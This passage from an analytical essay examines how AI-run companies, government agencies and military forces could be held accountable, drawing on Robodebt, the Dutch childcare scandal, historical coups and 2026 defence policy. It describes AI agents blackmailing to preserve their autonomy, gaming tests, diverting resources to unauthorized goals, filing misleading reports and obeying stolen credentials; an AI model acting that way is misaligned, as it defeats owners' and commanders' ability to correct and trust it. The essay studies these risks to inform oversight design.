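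Their solution is a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Its owners must be people whose names are on record, but AI agents run it. An owner gives a digital key to a top-level AI manager, which can then do anything the law allows the company to do. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents, for example letting one view network settings but not change them, and another spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check an agent's permission before dealing with it. Each action would also leave a record linking it through the delegation chain to the company and its owners.

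A victim wouldn't have to identify which agent had harmed her, because she could sue the A-corp. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job, but an A-corp would be responsible for everything done with its credentials.

The amount a victim could recover would depend on how much money the company had. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had invested. If an A-corp with $50,000 caused $2 million of harm, it could compensate the victim for at most 2.5% of the harm. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had left the company with too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. Anyone who negligently built a harmful agent could also be liable.

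Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented would deter nothing. But an owner who faced the whole $2 million bill might decide not to use AI agents for dangerous work at all. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience shows that the milder rule isn't enough. They also suggest that the law may eventually have to require A-corps for capable agents, since a careless or dishonest owner could otherwise run an agent without one.

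The proposal is meant to influence AI managers as well as owners. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and a company that breaks the law may lose both. A manager that plans ahead would therefore have reason to obey the law and keep its key from agents it doesn't trust. Companies that chose their agents badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as single agents with coherent goals, even if nobody knows how many AI systems each contains.

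This prediction depends on AI managers guarding their company's resources. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, at first failed to do this. Arbel and colleagues would answer that a company whose manager doesn't guard its resources soon fails, but an owner with other income may keep it going, as Anthropic did.

Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers, but nothing in the selection process makes those managers share the owners' goals. An A-corp in the hospital-bed business could have a named owner and pay every court judgment against it while leaving its rural customers waiting for repairs. The owner could correct this only if she heard about the delays and had kept a way to take back the key.

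## Government agencies staffed by AI

A government agency answers to several authorities, usually a legislature, a president or cabinet, and the courts, and it can take advantage of their disagreements, whereas the owner of an AI-run company can replace its managers without anyone else's agreement. Political scientists use the term "bureaucratic drift" for the gap between the policy that elected officials enacted and the policy that an agency carries out. They developed the idea for human officials, so its application to AI officials is still theoretical.

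### How far an agency can stray from the law

Suppose a legislature and a president disagree about how strictly to check people who claim a benefit. On a scale where higher numbers mean stricter checks, the legislature wants 0 and the president, who can veto laws, wants 4. They compromise on a law at 2, but the agency that runs the benefit wants 6.

The agency can carry out policy 4. The legislature would like to restore 2, but the president has exactly what he wants at 4 and would veto the change. If the agency tried 5, the legislature could pass a law just above 3, and the president would sign it because it is closer to 4 than 5 is. If the agency tried 6, the legislature and the president could agree on anything down to just above 2. The agency's best choice is therefore 4, because no change from there suits both the legislature and the president.

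The agency can drift like this even if everybody knows that it is two points away from the law. How far it can drift depends on how far apart the politicians are in what they want. If the president had wanted 1, the agency could have gone no further than 1. The model leaves out judges, who might order the agency back to 2, but only if the law is clear and somebody sues.

In the late 1980s, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians who can't easily correct an agency afterwards will constrain it in advance. They thought this explained many tedious administrative procedures. If an agency has to publish its proposals, wait for comments and give reasons, it can't surprise politicians with a finished policy, and the people the law was meant to help have time to complain.

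The German sociologist Max Weber worried more about officials' knowledge than about their aims. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he compared a minister facing trained officials to a "dilettante" facing experts, and he thought officials protected this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. His remedy was a parliament with the power to question officials and inspect their files.

### What changes when the officials are AI

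Junior staff set much of an agency's policy through thousands of small decisions, such as whether a caseworker accepts an excuse for a late form. With AI staff, this discretion would move to one or two models and a few pages of instructions. That should reduce drift caused by caseworkers who dislike the law. But the head of the agency could also change the policy overnight by editing a paragraph of those instructions, and no caseworker would be there to tell a journalist.

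A legislature could treat a change in the model's instructions as a change in policy and require the agency to publish it in advance. The same instructions may still produce different decisions after a supplier updates the model, so the agency could also run a fixed set of old cases before and after each update and publish how many of the decisions changed.

Errors would also spread differently. If 1,000 officials decide 200 claims each and 30 of them misread a rule, those 30 will get up to 6,000 claims wrong. If one model decides all 200,000 claims and misreads the rule, it can get every claim wrong that the rule affects. The human errors are also easier to notice, because two neighbours in the same situation may get different answers and compare them, while the model would give both the same wrong answer. Once somebody finds the model's error, though, the agency can reopen every affected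 case, which is much harder when the misreading is scattered among 30 of 1,000 officials.

AI officials could improve records by noting the facts and rule they used in every case. This would weaken the secrecy Weber complained about if parliament could see the records and had people able to understand them.

The people who understand an agency's AI may work for a contractor. If the agency no longer employs anyone who has decided a claim, it depends on its supplier to explain what the system does, and its senior officials become amateurs, like its minister. The way the supplier is paid can make this worse. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare will pay for them. Under Medicare's published terms, the companies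 earn a share of the spending they prevent, and a licensed clinician has to approve any refusal. The clinician is a safeguard if she has time to disagree with the software. But a company that earns more when treatments are refused has a reason to make disagreeing difficult, even if its AI does exactly what the company asks.

A minister may also choose a harmful policy and later blame the machine that carried it out. To tell this apart from drift, an investigator has to find out who knew what the system was doing, and whether they let it continue. Two scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, have left enough evidence to answer both questions.

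### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia began using software to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. According to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure. The software compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

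The mistake came from income averaging, which assumes that people earn the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed A$500 a fortnight for the second half. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she appears to owe all A$6,500 she received, when she owes nothing.

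The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt royal commission prosecutions* (2023). The Australian Prime Minister's statement on the royal commission's final report gives a broader count of more than 500,000 victims, though it comes from the party that replaced the government responsible.

Senior people had good reason to know that the scheme was unlawful. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed Robodebt concerns* (2023) reports that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging was against the law. The royal commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who led the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent because the minister, Scott Morrison, wanted to pursue it and the savings depended on averaging.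 Bill Shorten, a minister in the rival government that followed, says in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* that the commission rejected as untrue part of Morrison's evidence about what officials had told him. Morrison has rejected the findings against him. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

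Correction took more than four years partly because each victim had to object separately. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued even though members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging many times and oversight agencies held several inquiries. The tribunal's rulings at this level were unpublished and settled only the case in hand, so the department could accept a loss, cancel one debt and keep sending notices to everyone else. The department recovered an average of about A$2,000 a person, which was too little for most people to justify taking a case to a higher court. In November 2019, after legal aid lawyers took up the matter, the government conceded a case in the Federal Court, and the scheme ended the next year.

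The software did what its designers intended, and its arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet. Ministers and senior officials chose the method and defended it for years, so they can't reasonably blame the machine. The scheme was still a case of bureaucratic drift from the law, because parliament had based the benefit on what people actually earned in each fortnight. The agency carried out a different policy that suited the minister, much as the agency in the line model can carry out 4.

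### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. For more than a decade, it used small errors as grounds to reclaim the full amount. A parent who received €12,000 in a year and couldn't prove she had paid the last €100 of her own share might have to repay all €12,000. Officials wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them repayment plans. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were harmed, but has since recognized more than 35,000 as victims.

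Software played a smaller part here than in Australia. It influenced who came under suspicion, but people and the law determined how harsh the consequences were. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a risk model that the authority used from 2013 to score applications for possible errors. The model learned from past cases, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

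Again, an insider had recognized the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and members of parliament saw it only in 2020. The national ombudsman also criticized the authority in 2017.

The parents had less help from the courts than Robodebt's victims eventually did. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. Parliament had passed the strict law, and it had demanded tougher action against fraud after a gang of foreign claimants made headlines in 2013. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament, officials and judges had all contributed, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

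Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show that a state can apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people for years despite warnings from its own lawyers. Neither case is evidence that software will develop goals of its own. The closest example of drift caused by a machine is the Dutch model's use of nationality as a risk indicator, and people had supplied that indicator. AI officials might refuse to apply an unlawful rule, which Robodebt's software couldn't do. But if they applied it, there might be nobody inside the agency to object in writing, as the lawyer Sandra Palmen did in the Dutch case.

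### What governments had handed over by late 2026

Some countries have let computers decide simple cases for years. Australian social security law treats a decision made by a computer program as a decision by the head of the department. This gives citizens an official whose decisions they can appeal, but it also means the law treats her as having made decisions she has never seen. German law allows a fully automated administrative decision only where a specific rule permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. AI agents would be most useful in cases that need discretion, but no government appears to have published a rule that lets them make the final decision in those cases.

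Albania has an AI minister, Diella, but the decree appointing the cabinet made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for its creation and functioning. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. In September 2025 Rama promoted it to his cabinet and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports. But Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree didn't list Diella as a member of the cabinet.

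The Albanian Government lists 972,000 interactions with Diella by September 2025 and 36,000 documents with its digital seal, but no decision-making powers. Rama was more explicit, saying "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*.

Diella's role in tenders remained unclear a year later. In September 2026 the head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026). Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse its leaders of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, though nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to do it. The opposition has asked the Constitutional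 Court who would be accountable for any decision Diella made.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system in which AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second AI, Gjoni, and said that bidders could check the whole process by hand, which departs from the original idea, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. The AI may gain influence through the risk analysis, since officials will probably look hardest at the bids it marks as risky.

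Unlike the bed company's directors, who had a legal right to decide but no real authority, Diella has a title but no legal right to decide and, so far, nothing to decide. The more immediate danger is that people will use it to hide misconduct. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that officials who favour a bidder could tamper with the code or training data of a system that nobody can audit, and leave no trace. Citizens would have trouble distinguishing this misuse from an unintended error by the system. Rama has promised manual checks, which would help if he keeps that promise.

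### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that can do without human workers, and their worry applies to states too. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. Governments that depend on such taxes have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to pay. If AI did the work and a few companies paid the taxes, a government could neglect most of its citizens without losing revenue, and it would have much more reason to listen to the companies.

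In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to what happens in countries that live on oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting countries tend to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison suggests that established institutions can survive when a government no longer depends economically on its citizens, though no oil state has been able to do without human officials and soldiers.

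Elections and courts give people influence over government that doesn't depend only on their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments compete for their support because they vote. The victims of Robodebt had hardly any economic power but still won in the Federal Court. The opposition promised a royal commission and established one after winning the 2022 election. Dutch voters, however, returned Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party to first place two months after his cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal.

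I find this reply convincing for a state that automates only its benefits offices, but less convincing for one that automates everything. Elections and courts protect people only if somebody counts the votes honestly and enforces the judgments. If AI systems did both jobs, that protection would depend on whom the systems obeyed.

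## Armed servants who seized power and AI-operated forces

Courts and election officials rely on soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, so a state that automated its armed forces would need to be sure whom those forces obeyed. Rulers have long worried about this with human soldiers. A force strong enough to protect a ruler from every enemy is also strong enough to remove him, and weakening it may leave him unprotected. No country is known to have handed an entire force to AI, so the evidence comes from human armies, government rules and war games in which language models play the leaders.

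### Three forces that took power

The Roman emperor Augustus set up his household troops, the Praetorian Guard, in the 20s BC and took precautions against them. He paid guardsmen about three times as much as ordinary legionaries and kept most of them in towns outside Rome. Later he split the command between two prefects, chosen from below the senatorial class so that neither could plausibly claim the throne. Sejanus, a prefect under the next emperor, became sole commander and in about AD 23 moved the whole Guard into one camp at the edge of the city, far from the nearest legion.

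On 28 March 193, two or three hundred Praetorian guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline during his 87 days in power. According to the historian Cassius Dio, the Guard then auctioned the throne, with one bidder inside the camp and the other shouting his offers from outside the wall. Didius Julianus won by offering each guardsman 25,000 sesterces, roughly six years' pay, and reigned for 66 days. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, tricked the guardsmen into assembling without their weapons, and dismissed them all.

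The same Guard had removed no emperor between 98 and 180. Most new emperors in those years had an accepted claim and the support of the frontier armies, so the Guard had no vacant throne to sell.

Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought Turkish boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea after free-born troops deserted him. He had the boys trained as cavalry in barracks on an island in the Nile. These mamluks, or slave soldiers, had no relatives or land in Egypt and owed their position to him, so he expected them to be more loyal. They served him faithfully until he died in November 1249, during a French crusade, and helped defeat the crusaders the following February.

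But the mamluks were loyal to the man who had raised them, not to his son Turanshah. The new sultan gave the best posts to his own followers. Chroniclers describe him drunkenly slicing the tops off candles and promising to do the same to the mamluks. The mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250, and mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

When the last Visconti duke of Milan died without a son in 1447, the citizens declared a republic and hired the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza to defend it against Venice. Sforza needed Milan's money to pay his soldiers, which seemed to make him safe to hire, but he soon acquired nearby Pavia, which gave him an income of his own. He also had a claim to Milan because he had married the duke's daughter. He beat the Venetians in September 1448, changed sides a month later and blockaded Milan. In early 1450 its starving citizens let him in, and he became duke.

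The English captain John Hawkwood, also a mercenary, extorted 130,000 florins from Florence in 1375 in return for not attacking it. Yet he later commanded the city's army and was still in its service when he died in 1394. Florence gave him a pension and citizenship, and it had a working government, so there was no power vacuum for him to fill. Some guards have been much more loyal than self-interest can explain. When mutinous imperial troops sacked Rome on 6 May 1527, 147 of the pope's 189 Swiss guards died while the others got him to safety.

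The Praetorians seized power for money, the mamluks because they feared for their posts, and Sforza because he wanted a state. But all three acted when the old ruler had died or the new one had barely established himself, and when no nearby force was strong enough to stop them.

### How rulers guard against their guards

A simple calculation suggests why opportunity can matter more than pay. Suppose loyal service is worth 1 to a commander, a successful coup 10, and a failed one −30, since he would probably be killed. He gains by attempting a coup only if its chance of success is above 77.5%. Doubling the reward for loyalty raises that threshold only to 80%, so a commander with an 85% chance would still gain from a coup. A second armed unit that cut his chance to 50% would make loyalty the better choice even without the larger reward.

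Rulers have therefore set up rival units, moved commanders before their soldiers grew attached to them, and kept control of pay and supplies. China's Song dynasty went further than most. Its founder, Taizu, came to power in 960 when his troops proclaimed him emperor, and he did not want another general to do the same. He persuaded his senior generals to retire, and the dynasty rotated units so that commanders and soldiers would not form close ties. No general replaced the dynasty, but it lost northern China to invaders in 1127, and many historians blame its defeats partly on these precautions.

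Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), Erica De Bruin examined the security forces of 110 countries over much the same period. She found that coup attempts were more likely to fail where the ruler had armed units outside the regular army's control. But creating such a unit raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, presumably because army officers saw it as a threat and acted before it was ready.

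The precautions also make armies less effective in battle. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) studied wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and found that armies fought worse when their governments had divided them in this way. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein for years promoted officers for loyalty and restricted their training and freedom to act, and his army fought poorly against Iran. After serious defeats in 1986 he relaxed these controls for part of the army, and in April 1988 it recaptured the Faw peninsula in less than two days.

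### Four ways for command to fail

A force has command integrity if it obeys its lawful commanders and nobody else, stays within its orders and reports truthfully. Human forces have violated each of these conditions, and not always by staging a coup. Robert Clive's conquest in Bengal went beyond his orders, for example, and American officers in Vietnam inflated their body counts.

An order to an AI-operated unit could go wrong at every step. In this example, a prime minister tells the army to keep weapons from reaching insurgents over a river bridge. The army must not fire across the border, and it must end the operation at midnight, when a ceasefire begins.

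| Step | What should happen | How command could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister issues the order | The system checks that she sent it and has the authority | A rebel minister sends his own order with stolen codes, and the system obeys an unlawful commander |
| A planning AI drafts options | A general chooses one that fits the order | Every option includes shelling a depot across the border, which exceeds the order |
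| An AI manager assigns drones | It passes on the border and midnight limits | It leaves out midnight, and the drones exceed the order by attacking during the ceasefire |
| The drones patrol the road | They stop early when the prime minister brings the ceasefire forward | Jamming blocks her message, and they fail to carry out a lawful order |
| AI agents report the results | The prime minister learns what the drones hit and how certain they were | The summary lists fourteen weapons lorries and omits that three may have carried grain, so the report is false |

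The false report may be the most serious of these failures, because it can hide the others. If the prime minister hears about fourteen weapons lorries and nothing else, she will probably use the same system again tomorrow. The first failure requires a thief, but the rest could come from machines that are trying to obey, so the example does not depend on an AI that wants power.

Several of these failures happen in software that is separate from any weapon. The think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, rules written for drones might not cover the planning program that chose their targets.

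### What changes when the soldiers are AI

An AI unit has no pay to demand, no family to enrich and no shared grievance against a new sultan, so it lacks most of the motives behind the three seizures. The mamluks also feared losing their place, and that motive may remain, since some agents in Anthropic's simulated companies used blackmail to preserve their autonomy.

An AI system that wanted power might also be restrained much less than a human general by fear of failure, unless it cared about being retrained. In the calculation above, a commander who lost nothing by failing would gain from attempting a coup at any chance of success above 10%.

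Rival units protect a ruler only if they decide independently. If two forces each have a 10% chance of backing a coup and decide independently, the chance that both will back it is 1%. If both run on the same model, that chance could be close to 10%. A government could buy the second force's AI from another developer, but the forces might then work together less easily, and similar training could still give both models the same fault. Rotation would do even less, because a new copy of a model has the same dispositions as the old one. At most, it would clear whatever the old copy had stored in its memory.

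Control of supplies carries over best to AI-operated forces. A human army can live off the land for a while, but drones soon need power, ammunition and repairs. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code from higher authority, so that the troops holding a weapon could not use it on their own. A similar lock on an AI unit's weapons would protect against a fault in the unit's model.

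Such a lock would not help if the wrong person had the code. The Praetorians could have refused Didius Julianus's bid, but an AI-operated force that checked only credentials would obey anyone who had them. Beanstalk's treasury was lost in a similar way, to a man who had borrowed the votes for a few seconds. Human refusals to follow orders also helped defeat the Moscow coup of 1991, and an AI-operated force would lack that safeguard unless its developers had built in a substitute.

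Locks and checks also slow a force down. Nuclear planners have long wanted weapons that always work when a lawful commander orders their use and never work otherwise. Each extra lock helps prevent unauthorized or accidental use, but adds some risk that the weapon will fail when ordered. A commander who expects an enemy's drones to act in seconds will want fewer locks.

### Rules on human judgement in late 2026

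American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The policy requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a weapon that selects its own targets can satisfy the rule.

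In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It also calls for controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system. These two requirements together come close to command integrity. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated directive appears to be public.

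The Pentagon had meanwhile revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the April 2026 text describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

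The official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, so the two are compatible. But the change would matter a great deal, because an action that a human now has to start would instead go ahead unless she noticed a problem in time, even if she was busy or unsure. If an AI system proposes forty strikes an hour, she has ninety seconds for each, and her authority could easily become nominal. More AI might also prevent mistakes. Several targeting experts hope, for instance, that software could check a proposed target against public maps and alert a person to anything odd.

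The Pentagon has not always followed its own guidelines for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. An unmonitored system could exceed its orders for a long time before anyone noticed. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts by February 2026.

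The department is also reorganizing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but the project's leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing powers without new legislation. The command would build and supply drones under human officers, so it is not an AI-run force, though it could provide much of the equipment for one.

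Some members of Congress want firmer limits. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep lethal force under human authority.

International rules are further off. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The countries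 that rely most on such weapons can therefore block a treaty, even after two more years of talks.

### Nuclear decisions

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress passed a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision.

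Trump's June memorandum has made the American position less clear. It rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The statement by Congress is still in place. Nothing in the June memorandum suggests that Trump wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons, but it does not mention them.

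Keeping a human in the loop protects against an unauthorized launch better than it protects against a false report. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had in fact set off the alarm. An officer who received a polished AI summary that left out such odd details might have no reason to doubt it.

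### Who may change a military model

The most prominent dispute of 2026 between an AI developer and a defence ministry was about whether a supplier may limit what its model does. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks but objected to its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough to operate such weapons. In February Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk.

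The company challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but held that they did not matter. It found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that the company might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorized.

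The two sides feared different failures of command integrity. The Pentagon worried that lawful orders would not be carried out because a private company disagreed with them, while Anthropic worried that unreliable weapons would do things nobody had ordered, or that officials would use its model to spy on citizens. Both fears are reasonable. An elected government should not need a supplier's permission for each lawful operation, just as Milan should not have needed Sforza's. But a supplier that knows its model is unreliable may be the first to notice a danger the buyer would rather ignore.

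The June memorandum addresses the Pentagon's fear by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, or materially change it, without the federal government's knowledge and approval. It does not specify which official may approve a change, or require more than one to agree. One determined official could therefore alter the model's loyalties from inside the government, the danger Forethought describes in its study of AI-enabled coups. Requiring approval from two officials who answer to different superiors would help, though it would cause some delay.

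### Language models in war games

Recent war games give some idea of how AI might advise leaders in a crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models chose actions from a scale on which the use of smaller, tactical nuclear weapons started at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

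The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Some coverage went further, including Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Payne stresses a large gap between threatening nuclear weapons and using them, and all-out war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of a game. Under deadline pressure, GPT-5.2 used at least tactical weapons in every game. Two of those games ended in all-out war, but only because simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's moves above the levels it had chosen, which were already extreme at 950 and 725.

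The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it, and newer models have since replaced all three. It also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more cautious. A 2024 study led by Max Lamparth used a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare the decisions of 214 national security experts with those of simulated teams run by language models. The two groups agreed on the whole but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose.

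Payne's games don't test command integrity, because the models held supreme command and had no superior to obey. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though militaries already use such models to support decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation and bargaining.

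For an adviser, the most worrying result may be that Payne's models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. A planning AI with the same habit could give a president five options, none of which involved backing down. The president would make the final decision, as the rules require, but the list would leave out an option she might have preferred, as happened to the hospital-bed company's directors. She could insist that every list include at least one concession, drafted by human advisers who haven't seen the AI's plans.

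## Markets, competition and audits as checks

A president can insist on hearing from human advisers, but many company owners won't take the trouble. Optimists about AI-run firms reply that competition will make up for much of this lack of oversight, because a firm whose AI wastes resources on its own ends will lose out to rivals whose AIs don't. The evidence on both sides comes from theory and simulated markets. Audits are the main alternative, and the best evidence on them comes from an experiment with human auditors.

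The classic argument for selection among firms, which the economist Armen Alchian made in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), is that an economy can fill up with profitable firms even if nobody running them knows how to earn a profit. In his illustration, thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road, although none of the drivers knew about the petrol. Likewise, the AI managers that survive might be the good ones even if no owner could tell which ones were good.

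How much waste a firm can survive depends on its profit margin. A firm that spends $97 for every $100 of revenue can't afford an AI that wastes another $4, but a firm that spends $70 can afford it indefinitely. Alchian pointed out that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. If all of them rent the same AI model and it wastes the same share of their money, none of them gains an advantage and the waste continues.

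A more serious problem is that markets select for profit rather than for following human direction. Suppose one hospital-bed company keeps its founders' promise to rural hospitals and earns 5% a year on its capital, while another has moved its crews to the cities and earns 9%. If they start out the same size and reinvest everything, the second will be twice as large as the first after about 19 years. Competition would probably weed out an agent that mined cryptocurrency on the company's servers, but here it favours the company that drifted from what its founders wanted.

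### How prices restrain a wasteful agent

Prices might restrain misaligned agents even if no firm went bankrupt. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy of many small firms, each with a fixed amount of AI capacity. In each firm, an AI agent uses part of the capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to a task that nobody authorized. A coding agent, for instance, might use computing time to find ways to pass its tests instead of writing software that works. The firm then hires people to work with the capacity that goes to useful work. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity.

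The agent cares about the firm's expected profit and about a proxy score, a measure of apparent achievement that has no value to the owner. The score is ψ log(1 + b/b0), where ψ is the weight the agent gives it and b0 determines how quickly the gains from further diversion shrink. One more unit of diversion adds ψ/(b0 + b) to the score, but the firm loses the profit that the unit would have earned. The firm might have lost some of that profit anyway, because a disaster could hit every firm at once. If m is the share of income expected to survive, the agent diverts capacity until

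m × (marginal profit) = ψ/(b0 + b)

Suppose ψ and b0 are both 1 and marginal profit is 0.5. If there is no risk of disaster, m is 1 and the agent diverts 1 unit, because 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If there is a 25% chance of a disaster that would destroy 80% of income, m is 0.8. If marginal profit stays the same, m times marginal profit falls to 0.4 and diversion rises to 1.5.

Prices restrain agents from diverting AI capacity because the marginal profit from useful capacity rises when agents in every firm divert more. With less useful AI to work alongside, people are worth less to employers, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so each agent has more to lose by diverting another unit. In Pinter's main illustration, halving the useful capacity raises the value of the next useful unit by 74%.

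This differs from Alchian's selection because no firm has to close. But it works only if the agent values the firm's profit to some extent, since an agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages.

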